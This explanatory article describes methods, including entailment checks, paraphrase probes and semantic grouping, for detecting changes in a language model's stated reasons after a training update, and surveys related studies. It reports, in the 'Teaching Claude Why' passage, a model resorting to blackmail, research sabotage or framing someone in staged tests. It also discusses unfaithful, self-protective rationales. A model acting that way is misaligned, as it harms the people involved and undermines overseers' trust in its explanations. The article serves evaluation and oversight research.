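# Entailment and Paraphrase Checks for Changes in a Model's Stated Reasons After Training

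## What does it mean for a model's stated reasons to drift?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give a reason along with an answer. After further training, a new version of a model can give the same answer to a question with a different reason, or a different answer with the same reason. Checks for rationale drift compare the reasons a model gives in reply to the same questions before and after this training.

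A rationale is the reason a model states for an answer or an action. Many models write out reasoning text, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) uses "rationale" only for these reasoning steps. The broader use also includes explanations that follow an answer, which are the usual kind for refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and found that only about 3% of refusals had an explanation before the refusal. Developers first used chain of thought to raise accuracy, but Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, suggests that its most consequential use may be as an explanation people read to find out why the model reached its conclusion.

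A training update is any further training that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Fine-tuning does this by training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning does it by rewarding some outputs over others. Developers save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The cleanest comparison is between the checkpoints just before and just after an update, but outsiders seldom have access to both. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers change weights, safety policies and serving systems while the access point stays the same, so a customer who notices different behaviour cannot easily tell which of these changed.

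Rationale drift is a change, from one version of a model to another, in the reasons the model gives when asked the same questions, beyond the variation within a single version. The definition excludes that variation because a model may give two different reasons when asked the same question twice, with no training in between.

### One request, two versions

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write him a job reference for work he never did. Before an update, the chatbot declines, and its stated reason is that the letter would deceive an employer who relies on it. After the update, it still declines, but its stated reason is that the chatbot could be blamed for a false document.

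That is one of four possible outcomes when two versions of the model get the same question. The table shows the other three, using the same request.

| | The reason stays | The reason changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer stays** | Both versions decline because the letter would deceive the employer. | Both decline, the old one because the letter would deceive the employer, the new one because it could take the blame for a false document. |
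| **The answer changes** | The old version declines because the letter would deceive the employer. The new one remarks that the letter would deceive the employer, and writes it anyway. | The old version declines because the letter would deceive the employer. The new one writes the letter, on the ground that the man answers for what he sends. |

Something like a new answer with the old reason does occur, at least within a single model, even though a reason against writing the letter ought to stop the model from writing it. Jeripity Venkata showed eight models documents that contradicted well-known or obscure facts, under prompts that favored either the document or the model's own knowledge. In 71 pairs of replies, the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. After removing phrases such as "the document says", he measured how similar the reasoning in each pair was. Pairs with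 opposite answers scored 0.784, close to the 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and far above the 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, when asked about Tsutomu Seki, one model said in both replies that he was a Japanese astronomer who had found a comet in 1965 and taught guitar, but it partly accepted the claim that he was a politician in one reply and rejected it in the other.

This measure mostly tracks shared subject matter, so it may understate a difference confined to one sentence. The pairs also come from two prompts to the same model, with no training update in between. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that when a model's answer changes, its stated reasoning will change too.

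### Why the reason matters when the answer stays

The example shows the case of most interest here, in which both versions decline and only the stated reason changes. A tester who looks only at what the chatbot did will see no difference. Does the change in reason matter?

Suppose the man comes back and says a friend has agreed to pose as his old manager when the employer calls. He wants advice on what the friend should say. The old reason for declining still applies because the employer would be relying on a lie, but the new reason, as stated, does not, because the request involves no document. A model that acted on its stated reason would decline before the update and might coach the friend after it, though it might also decline for some other reason that the first request didn't bring out. A test set containing only the letter won't show this difference, since both reasons support declining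 it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, Claude's developer, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in staged scenarios where it could pursue its goals through blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant never misbehaved, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then had a model write new replies under extra instructions, such as to act openly and within established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant never misbehaved in these transcripts either, but it was more likely to reason about the ethics of the situation. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

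The model was taught the same behavior both times, but the accompanying reasons made a large difference to what it did afterwards. "Reasoning" here means the explanation a user would see, which is the kind of text a drift check collects. The reasons may not account for the whole gap, though, because the extra instructions may also have improved the replies in other ways.

 

Kutasov and colleagues studied a related question by varying the reasons in the training data. They did not compare a model's stated reasons before and after an update and use the difference to predict its behaviour.

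*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, raises the same worry as the invented example. It considers a rule that tells the model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does the person no good. The worry is that a model that learns this rule may come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". This is a developer's expectation about how training generalizes, offered without a measurement. But it describes the same kind of change as the move from "this would deceive the employer" to "I could take the blame", in which concern for someone else gives way to self-protection.

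Drift is not in itself a fault. If the chatbot had worried about blame before the update and about the employer after it, the amount of drift would be the same, but most people would welcome it. Developers sometimes aim for such a change. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that it gave up a list of standalone principles because models need to understand why it wants certain behaviour if they are to cope with new situations. An update with that aim would be disappointing if it left every rationale unchanged. A drift check can show that the reasons changed, but deciding whether they improved requires a separate judgment.

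The argument from the phone call also has a gap, because it holds only for a model that acts on the reason it states. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

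Both reasons for declining the job reference are plausible, but either could be unfaithful. Perhaps both versions of the model decline because the request resembles others they were trained to decline, and they add the sentence about the employer or the blame afterwards. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that current training favours convincing explanations over accurate ones, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that stated moral justifications did not match the chosen action in some of the 13 models it covered. So a change of rationale is first of all a change in what the model writes, and the actual reason for declining may be the same.

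### What a comparison of outcomes misses

Most tests of updated models look at outcomes. Chishti and colleagues define behavioural drift that way, through lower accuracy, more refusals of requests the model used to accept, and output in the wrong format. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the benefits of a deployed system against its costs and risks, reduce the comparison to one number:

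D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request from the traffic the system handles, and t and t+1 are consecutive versions of the system. The function g gives the type of outcome a version produces for that request, such as answering, abstaining, escalating to a person or authorizing an action. D is the probability that the two versions produce different types of outcome. A tester estimates D on a fixed set of requests. If 1,000 requests go to both versions and the type of outcome differs for 20 of them, the estimate of D is 0.02.

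The job reference adds nothing to D because both versions decline. An update could replace the reason behind every refusal in the test set, and D would still be 0.02. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that D cannot detect a change in an answer's content when the outcome type stays the same. They advise pairing it with a correctness score, which would catch a wrong date or dose but not the new reason for declining the letter, because declining is correct before and after the update. They also note that a nonzero D is not a failure in itself, for the same reason that drift in rationales is not.

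An experiment on much smaller models suggests that accuracy can stay high while the basis for a model's verdicts shifts. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, fine-tuned two small text classifiers and used a fixed set of test examples to track how much each input word contributed to the verdict from one pass through the training data to the next. In one run, he gave about 80% of the training examples an extra marker word that revealed the right label. The classifiers' reliance on the marker peaked around the third of five passes, while accuracy on clean text stayed high. Dhayalkar calls the change in word contributions "explanation drift", although his classifiers don't state any reasons.

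A finer g could include the kind of reason in the outcome. Li and colleagues did roughly this for refusals, sorting the reasons into none, lack of capability, the developer's policy, and ethics. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its own. Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, instead asked whether models that refused to help someone get round an unjust or absurd rule had noticed what was wrong with it. Models refused 75.4% of such requests, yet they engaged with the case against the rule in 57.5% of cases. Counting refusals alone would group replies that grant the rule is absurd with replies that never consider whether it is.

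Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, come closer to a comparison over time. Every two weeks they asked chatbots to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics, and they sorted the reasons for refusing into length, content policy, unverified information and legal risk. Length accounted for 69.8% of refusals by GPT-4.1 but only 5.2% of those by its successor, GPT-5, for which legal risk was a far more common reason. GPT-5 also refused fewer pages, and largely different ones, so the figures combine any change in its reasons with a change in what it refused. They therefore don't establish that it developed a new concern about blame, as the invented chatbot did. Dai and colleagues also don't assume that the stated reasons are the real ones.

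Labels can also hide drift, as the job reference example shows. Li and colleagues count harm, illegality and the risk of breaking the law all as ethics. "The letter would deceive an employer" fits that label, and "I could take the blame for a false document" might well be put under it too, in which case a change from one reason to the other would not change the label. A different list might separate them, but any list fixed in advance can separate only the reasons its makers thought to distinguish.

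Comparing the wording has the opposite problem, because the wording can change while the reason stays the same. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tracks how a model's explanations of its code changed as the instructions were reworded step by step. Many explanations became noticeably different to a reader, yet more than half of those still came with code that passed the original tests. Similarly, if the updated chatbot declined the letter because "whoever hires you would be misled", it would be giving the old reason in different words.

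A check can use entailment to compare the meaning of two rationales. Text A entails text B if a reader who accepts A would conclude that B is true. If two rationales entail each other, the check treats them as having the same meaning, however different the phrasing. "The letter would deceive an employer who relies on it" does not by itself entail that the chatbot could take the blame, or vice versa, though scoring such a pair takes some care.

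A paraphrase probe is a reworded question with the same meaning as the original. It tests whether the answer and the reason stay the same when only the phrasing changes. If the old chatbot talks about the deceived employer when the man asks for a "reference", and about blame when he asks for a "letter of recommendation", then it had both reasons before the update. A tester who tried only one wording on each version could mistake the effect of the wording for drift.

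## How does an entailment check compare reasons from before and after an update?

In an entailment check, a tester asks the versions of the model from before and after the update the same fixed list of questions, each several times. The tester splits every rationale into single claims and passes pairs of old and new claims to an entailment judge, a model that classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each question, the tester then combines the results into a measure of how much the reasons have changed.

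Researchers developed most of these steps for other purposes, mainly to detect answers that a model has made up. Some of their choices need to change when the texts being compared are a model's stated reasons.

### Collecting the reasons

Both versions of the model must get the same questions, instructions and settings. Otherwise, a difference in their reasons could come from the prompts or settings rather than the update. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, make this one of their requirements for comparing any two checkpoints. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) used the same 500 maths problems at 20 checkpoints of a training run. Each checkpoint produced eight replies per problem at each of four temperatures (temperature is the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is).

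One reply per question isn't enough, because a model may give several reasons, some more often than others. Setting the temperature to zero hides the rarer ones. It also doesn't guarantee identical replies, partly because of rounding in the hardware (Liu 2025, *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*). Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough to estimate how uncertain a model is about an answer, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used ten. Telling two versions of a model apart may take more samples.

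The next step is to split each rationale into separate reasons. A refusal can give two reasons at once, such as "this letter would deceive an employer, and it may be illegal". Taken whole, that sentence entails a refusal that mentions only the employer, but the shorter refusal does not entail the longer one, so the judge would not count them as the same. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with biographies written by GPT-4, where two passages could agree on some facts and differ on others. They had a model break 21 biographies into 150 factual claims, then read the results and agreed with every split. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, use a simpler method and extract one terse answer from each reply. Doing the same with rationales would keep the main reason and discard any minor one.

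Splitting a passage into claims can also lose some of them. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tried three sets of instructions for the model that did the splitting. They chose the set that produced the best claims, although it missed about 0.25 claims per three-sentence passage, compared with 0.06 for another set. That choice suited their study because they later discarded some claims anyway to make the models comparable. A drift check should probably favor instructions that miss fewer claims, because the tester is looking for reasons that have only begun to appear, perhaps in half a sentence at the end of a refusal.

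Reasons pose a further difficulty because a list of bare claims doesn't show which of them the chatbot gave as its reason. Suppose the chatbot writes, "The letter would deceive an employer, and I could take the blame for it, which is why I can't help." It makes both claims, but arguably only the blame is its stated reason. It is safer to keep each claim's link to the answer, as in "the chatbot declines because it could take the blame".

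Wording each reason as a claim about *why the chatbot declines* also keeps the judge from inferring it from the request alone. Kuhn and colleagues give the judge the question along with each answer, because "Paris" entails "Paris is the capital of France" only when read as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" With reasons, the request can supply the very claim being tested. The man has told the chatbot that he never did the work, so anyone who reads his request already knows that the letter would deceive the employer. A judge that sees the request together with the new reason, about blame, could conclude that the old reason follows and report that nothing has been lost.

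### What the verdicts mean

The judge can be a small classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or a general language model with suitable instructions. Farquhar and colleagues show a language model a question and two answers, ask whether the first "semantically entails" the second, and have it reply with entailment, contradiction or neutral. The judge has to check each pair in both directions.

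Take the old reason to be that the chatbot declines because the letter would deceive the employer. The possible results are these.

| Does the old reason entail the new one? | Does the new reason entail the old one? | Result | The new version declines because... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Same reason | whoever hires the man would be misled. |
| Yes | No | Broader reason | the letter would deceive someone. |
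| No | Yes | Narrower reason | the letter would deceive the employer about his safety training. |
| No | No | Different reason | it could take the blame for a false document. |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Rejected reason | it could take the blame; deceiving the employer is no reason to decline. |

When entailment holds in only one direction, that direction suggests how refusals might change after the update. A chatbot whose reason has become broader may refuse more requests. For example, if it now objects to deceiving anyone, it has a reason to decline to write a false letter to a landlord. A chatbot whose reason has become narrower may refuse fewer, since one that objects only to deceiving an employer about safety training has no stated reason to decline a false letter about punctuality.

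Differences in detail matter less in research on made-up answers. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that handle both images and text, tells its judge to ignore differences in "detail level". Farquhar and colleagues give an example where ignoring them would have helped. Asked when a British broadcaster started its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Strict mutual entailment put the two answers in separate groups and made the model look uncertain, although the exact day probably didn't matter. For the biographies, they used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule is reasonable for dates, but for reasons it would merge "the employer" with "someone", and the tester would not learn that the reason had widened.

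"Different" is also a weaker finding than "rejected". A chatbot that declines because of the blame hasn't disputed the old reason and may give it again in its next reply. A reply saying that deceiving the employer is no reason to decline would be much stronger evidence of a change.

The instructions should limit the judge to what a claim states and the ordinary meanings of its words. Entailment depends on what a reader would conclude, and readers bring their own knowledge. In the example, someone might assume that whoever writes a deceptive letter risks being blamed for it, and so conclude that the old reason already contains the new one. A judge that adds assumptions like this will miss the change.

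Some methods turn the two verdicts into a single number. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several chains of thought from one model, claim by claim, with the distance

d(c, c′) = 1 − ½ [p(c ⇒ c′) + p(c′ ⇒ c)]

where p(c ⇒ c′) is the probability, according to the judge, that claim c entails claim c′. If both probabilities are 0.9, the distance is 0.1. If one is 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.5, whichever way round they are, so the number can't distinguish a broader reason from a narrower one. An unrelated claim and a contradictory one both end up near 1. A drift check loses a good deal by averaging this early.

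### Grouping reasons by meaning

Sampling each version twenty times, with one claim per sample, gives 400 pairs of old and new claims for a single question, and checking entailment in both directions produces 800 verdicts. The usual way to make the results manageable is to group claims that entail each other, then count how often each version's claims fall into each group.

The grouping comes from work on semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counting every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 0.94. But the first two mean the same, so the model really puts 0.9 on Paris, and the entropy falls to 0.33. In general,

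SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x)

where x is the question, c runs over the groups, and p(c | x) is the probability that an answer belongs to group c. High semantic entropy is a warning that the model may be making the answer up. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found that it told wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.790, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy over wordings reached only 0.691.

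The first claim starts a group. The tester then compares each later claim, in both directions, with one member of each existing group. The claim joins a group if it and that member entail each other, and starts a new group if it matches none. A drift check should pool the claims from both versions first, so that the same groups serve for both. With 40 claims and three groups, this takes fewer than 240 verdicts. Farquhar and colleagues also have a "discrete" variant that estimates p(c | x) by the share of samples in each group, so a tester needs only the model's text, not its internal probabilities.

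Here is an invented result for the job reference, in which every rationale gives one reason.

| The chatbot declines because... | Old version | New version | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| the letter would deceive the employer | 16 of 20 (0.80) | 9 of 20 (0.45) | −0.35 |
| the letter could break the law | 3 of 20 (0.15) | 4 of 20 (0.20) | +0.05 |
| it could take the blame | 1 of 20 (0.05) | 7 of 20 (0.35) | +0.30 |

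Semantic entropy rises from 0.61 to 1.05 (with natural logarithms), so the new version gives more varied reasons. Using this rise as the drift score would be a mistake, because entropy measures how spread out the reasons are, not which reasons they are. If the new version had cited blame 16 times, the law three times and deception once, its entropy would be 0.61, the same as before the update, although its main reason would have changed completely.

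A drift check therefore keeps the grouping and replaces the entropy. A natural choice is the total variation distance, which adds up the changes in share, ignoring their signs, and halves the sum:

TV = ½ Σ |p_old(c) − p_new(c)| = ½ (0.35 + 0.05 + 0.30) = 0.35

The distance is 0 if the two versions use each group at the same rate and 1 if they share no groups. Here, 0.35 means that seven of the 20 new samples would have to change group to restore the old mix. In the imagined case, where deception and blame trade places, the distance would be 0.75. Two sets of samples from one unchanged model would also differ somewhat, so the 0.35 needs to be compared with the measurement noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for changes in behaviour.

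Every move counts equally toward the distance. Seven samples moving from deception to the law would add as much as seven moving from deception to blame, though most people would worry more about the second change. It is therefore worth publishing the shares along with the distance.

Comparing shares of claims can mislead when rationales contain several claims. Suppose all 20 old rationales mention only deception, while all 20 new ones mention deception and seven also mention the risk of blame. Deception then makes up 20 of the 27 new claims, or 0.74, and the total variation distance is 0.26. Deception seems to have become less common, even though every rationale still mentions it. It would be clearer here to report the share of rationales that mention each reason, which stays at 100% for deception and rises from 0% to 35% for blame.

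To measure the whole update, the tester calculates the distance for each question and then takes the average, as Dhayalkar does with changes in word contributions over a fixed set of examples. Pooling all the reasons first would be wrong because opposite changes would cancel out. If the reasons for one question moved from deception to blame and those for another moved just as far from blame to deception, the pooled shares would be the same before and after. It also makes sense to compare reasons only among responses that give the same answer. If the new version sometimes writes the letter, its reasons for writing it will differ from the old version's reasons for declining, and the change of answer already explains that difference.

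### How groups go wrong

Grouping assumes that equivalence is transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they compare a new answer with only one member of each group. The assumption may hold for meanings, but it doesn't always hold for a judge's verdicts. For example, four reasons for declining might be that the letter would deceive the employer, that it would defraud the employer, that it would be fraud, and that it would be against the law. A judge could well accept each neighbouring pair as equivalent, even though the first and last are different reasons and the table above counts them separately.

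Methods differ in how they group claims linked by a chain of mutual entailments. If each claim is compared with only one member of a group, the result depends on which claim came first; Liu notes that Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this. *VISTA* avoids the problem by testing all pairs and joining any claims connected by a chain, but a single chain then merges every claim along it. Wright and colleagues let a claim join a group if it matches at least one member, then had to use another algorithm to break up the larger groups.

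Chaining gets worse under the looser matching rule, which counts entailment in one direction as a match. "The letter would deceive the employer" and "the chatbot could take the blame" might both entail the vaguer reason "writing the letter would be a bad idea". Both would then match it, so a single vague sample can put two different reasons in the same group.

Liu offers a more careful remedy that treats the judge's errors as random. The judge links two texts with probability p if they have the same meaning, and with another probability q if they don't. Spectral clustering, a standard technique for dividing networks, then looks for sets of texts with many links among themselves and few to the rest, so one stray link no longer merges two groups. The method requires the number of groups in advance, though this can be estimated from the links. Liu proves that the resulting entropy approaches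 the true value as the number of texts grows. The proof covers only random errors. If a judge regularly treats "fraud" and "against the law" as the same, more samples won't correct the mistake.

These errors can change the result substantially. If the chain from deception to the law merged those two groups, the distance in the example would fall from 0.35 to 0.30. If deception and blame merged, it would fall to 0.05, and the update would look harmless. Wrongly splitting a group raises the distance instead. Suppose the old version always writes "the employer", the new one always writes "whoever hires you", and the judge fails to match them. Deception then counts as two reasons, each given by only one version, and the distance rises to 0.80. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) notes the same pattern for entropy, where wrong merges understate the variation and wrong splits overstate it. An audit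 of 200 merged pairs in *Anchor and Check* (2026) found that 8% were clearly mistaken.

### Would embedding distance do as well?

A method that needs less computation uses an embedding model instead of a judge. The model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists then measures how far apart the texts are. Representing all the rationales in the example takes 40 embeddings.

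*Small Edits, Big Consequences* used this distance to measure how far the explanations of code moved with each edit to the instructions. Hiding the function's name moved the typical explanation by about 0.24, and further edits moved a quarter of them by about 0.35 or more. Explanations that moved by 0.30 or more were noticeably different to a reader. In more than half of these cases, the code still passed the original tests, and there the model had reused its old solution. In one problem, the edits replaced "characters" with terms such as "phonemes" and "morphemes". The explanation mentioned morphemes, but the code still split the text at the spaces.

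A large embedding distance between two explanations does not necessarily mean that the model's behavior changed. An entailment check would solve only part of this problem. A judge would recognize a mere rewording, which an embedding may not, but it would still have flagged the explanation about morphemes, because a statement about morphemes doesn't entail one about characters. The explanation's content had changed while the code stayed the same, and comparing explanations alone could not have shown that the code was unchanged. These changes also came from editing the question, with no training in between.

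The clearer weakness of embeddings is that they respond to subject matter, so "the letter would deceive the employer" and "the letter would not deceive the employer" can have similar embeddings. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* gives this as a reason for preferring entailment. This weakness is consistent with Jeripity Venkata's finding that a model's reasoning looked almost as similar when it led to opposite answers as when it led to the same one. The distance between two embeddings is also the same in both directions, so it can't show whether a reason has become broader or narrower.

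For grouping alone, embeddings can work nearly as well as entailment. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared two entailment methods and an embedding method with groupings made by people. All three agreed with the human groupings on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs, and the embedding method was only slightly behind. Wright and colleagues combine the two approaches by using embeddings to find the claims most similar to a given claim and sending only those to the entailment judge, so they don't have to test every pair among millions of claims.

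### Does the model accept what its reason implies?

So far the check has compared only what the two versions write. A tester can also use entailment to check whether a model's behavior fits its stated reason. If the reason entails an answer to another question, the tester can ask the model that question and see whether it gives that answer.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, start with the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would expect from this explanation that the model would also say penguins can fly, but when asked, it says they can't. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat cases like this as one of many kinds of failure in which a model's answers are each sensible but inconsistent with one another.

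To train a model to give explanations consistent with its other answers, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 read a question and its explanation, then write follow-up questions whose answers could be confidently guessed from the explanation. Claude 2 answered these in line with the explanation, and the team used the results to train a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They measured consistency as the share of follow-up answers that matched what a reader would expect from the explanation, using a language model in place of the reader. Average consistency rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on four question sets used in training, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven other sets, it rose from 76.1% to 79.4%, which they report as a relative gain of 4.5%.

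These gains are modest, and a model can become more consistent without improving. In the penguin example, the model can remove the conflict by giving a better reason, such as "most birds can fly", or by starting to say that penguins fly. In the paper's illustration of the training data, the model that writes the answers says that penguins fly. In practice, accuracy rose a little along with consistency. But when Llama 2 wrote its own training data for one of the question sets, consistency rose by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%, both in relative terms.

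A reason can also fail to support the answer it came with. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) describes GPT-4 citing "a lot of positive language" to explain both why a hotel review is genuine and why the same review is fake. The paper's measure compares the odds a model gives its answer with and without the explanation. If the explanation doesn't improve the odds, it doesn't support the answer. In tests with three fairly small models, between 62% and 86% of explanations failed to favour the answer over its opposite. Comparing old and new reasons would not detect this problem, because it doesn't test whether either reason supports its answer. An update could replace one unsupportive explanation with another and produce a large drift score.

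In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of follow-up questions to refusals. They ask Llama 3.1 8B for a rule describing how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and separately send it a request of that type. A panel of judges scores whether the response follows the rule, and reinforcement learning rewards the model when it does. The training can change either the rule or the behaviour to make them match.

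Adjusting the rules and adjusting the behaviour both had large effects. To test the rules, Gemini, Google's model, read each one and wrote requests that the model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The model refused 36% of these before training and 92% after training that adjusted the rules, and it still helped with 99% of the requests that its rules allowed. Training that adjusted the behaviour instead cut the success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. It did not make the rules a better guide to borderline requests, since Gemini predicted the model's refusals less well with the rules than without them.

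Without countermeasures, the model often drifted during training towards the rule "be safe" for every type of request. It is hard to catch a model breaking such a rule or to predict anything from it. Pres and colleagues therefore required each rule to specify what the model will write, what it won't, and under what conditions. They also chose judges with opposed ethical outlooks, who would tend to disagree about a vague rule and agree about a precise one. An update that makes a model's reasons vaguer could similarly raise the model's consistency score while making the reasons less informative.

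### Putting the old reasons to the new version

The same technique can compare a model before and after an update. The tester takes a reason that the old version gave and has a language model write new requests to which the reason clearly applies. For "the letter would deceive an employer who relies on it", it might write the earlier request for help with the friend's phone call, a request for an invented certificate, or one for a false date on a CV. Each of these would deceive an employer, so a model that acts on the reason should decline them all. The tester then gives the requests to both versions.

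The tester should include the old version. If the old version also helps with the phone call, it never acted on its stated reason, so the new version's willingness to help is no sign of change. The tester should also repeat the exercise with the new version's reasons, which gives four scores, one for each combination of old or new reasons with old or new answers.

The same drift score, say 0.35, could result from two different kinds of change. Suppose the old reasons correctly predict 90% of the old version's answers but only 60% of the new version's, while the new reasons predict 90% of the new version's. Then the behaviour and the stated reasons have changed together. Suppose instead that the old reasons predict 90% of both versions' answers, and the new reasons predict only 60% of the new version's. Then the new version still behaves as the old reasons predict, and the update seems to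 have changed mainly what the model writes about itself.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour while mixing in other training data that changed that behaviour. The models' explanations shifted to reflect the new behaviour. But these models were learning to explain themselves at the time, so an ordinary update might not have the same effect.

A stated reason for declining doesn't let the tester predict when the model will help. "I decline because this would deceive an employer" implies that the model will decline other requests that deceive employers, but nothing about requests that don't, since the model may have further reasons for declining those. If the new version refuses to help with an honest letter, that does not conflict with the old reason. To predict when a model will help, the tester has to ask for a fuller rule, like the kind Pres and colleagues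 use.

### How close existing studies come

As of December 2026, several published studies have run large parts of the procedure, but none appears to have run all of it, from sampling rationales to testing entailment in both directions, on checkpoints from before and after a training update.

Wright and colleagues use the closest method. They collected 1.7 million responses on 155 topics from 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, split them into 70 million claims and grouped the claims by mutual entailment. But they compare how varied the models' claims about the world are, not the reasons models give. Their measure, the exponential of the entropy, can be read as an effective number of different claims. For the job reference, it would rise from about 1.8 reasons to about 2.9. Like entropy, it would stay at 1.8 if deception and blame swapped frequencies.

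*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* collected reasoning on fixed questions from successive checkpoints, which is the right kind of data for an entailment check. It used a language model to find shifts in the reasoning, but did not test whether the reasoning at one checkpoint entails the reasoning at the next.

The most informative comparison of reasons across versions so far doesn't use entailment. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 recent models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Newer versions were often much harsher. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 rated as worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 4.6's. To test whether the newer version was finding more faults or judging the same faults more harshly, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the written critiques of 79 papers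 and had each version rate both sets. Replacing the old critiques with the new ones lowered the share of acceptances by 35 points on average, whichever version did the rating, so a change in the written reasons was enough to change the verdict. For a pair of GPT versions, the difference was only 4 points. Guo also cites Zhang and Yang (2026), who had a model label the reasons given by successive versions of open-weight judges. In two of the three series, most sizeable score changes came with a change in the defects the judge cited.

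Guo then had every critique rewritten in neutral language that kept the technical content and dropped the evaluative wording. Of the 35 points, 24 remained, so most of the effect did not depend on a harsher tone. The rewritten critiques from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 from Opus 4.6. These counts don't show whether Opus 5.5 kept the old objections and added more or replaced them with others. An entailment check on the individual objections could show this, because the new critiques would entail nearly all of the old objections only if Opus 5.5 had kept them.

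## What does rewording the question add?

So far, the tester has worded the request the same way for both versions of the model. That leaves open whether either version would give the same reason if the request were worded differently.

Researchers make three kinds of changes. Rewording the question while keeping its meaning tests whether the model's answer and reason depend on the phrasing. Changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the weather on the day the man asks, tests whether they depend on something irrelevant. Rewording the model's own reasoning, then letting the model finish, tests whether its answer depends on the reasoning's meaning or its exact wording. A drift check mainly needs reworded questions, but work on the other two changes shows how weakly a model's stated reason can be connected to its answer.

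### Rules of thumb

Two papers from one team come closest to comparing reasons across wordings. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 moral questions from an existing collection and had Vicuna-13B, a small open model, write five paraphrases of each. Eleven models answered them, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered only a tenth because access to them was limited. For every answer, the team generated a "rule of thumb", a short general judgment about right and wrong that would explain the answer. If the chatbot declined to write the job reference, the rule might be "You should not deceive an employer."

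Vicuna wrote these rules from the question and the answer, so each rule is its interpretation of another model's answer and not quite a stated reason. Some of the variation among the rules may therefore come from Vicuna.

To compare the rules for one question, Bonagiri and colleagues turn each into an embedding and treat the rules as points in a network, with a similarity between every pair. Each rule i has a share p_i of the total similarity:

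p_i = Σ_j sim(i, j) / Σ_i Σ_j sim(i, j)

The entropy of these shares is the graph entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, and the consistency score is

score = 1 − D · H / log n

where n is the number of rules and D, the scaling factor, is the average cosine distance between two rules. The entropy alone would be no use, because it is at its maximum both when all the rules are identical and when they are all equally unrelated. D separates the two cases. It is 0 for identical rules, which gives a score of 1.

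This D comes from *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the same work. That version also calculates the shares from distances and doesn't divide by log n. *SaGE* prints the average similarity in place of D and omits the minus sign in the entropy. As printed, the formula would give scores above 1, and restoring only the minus sign would give identical rules the lowest score. Neither fits the published results.

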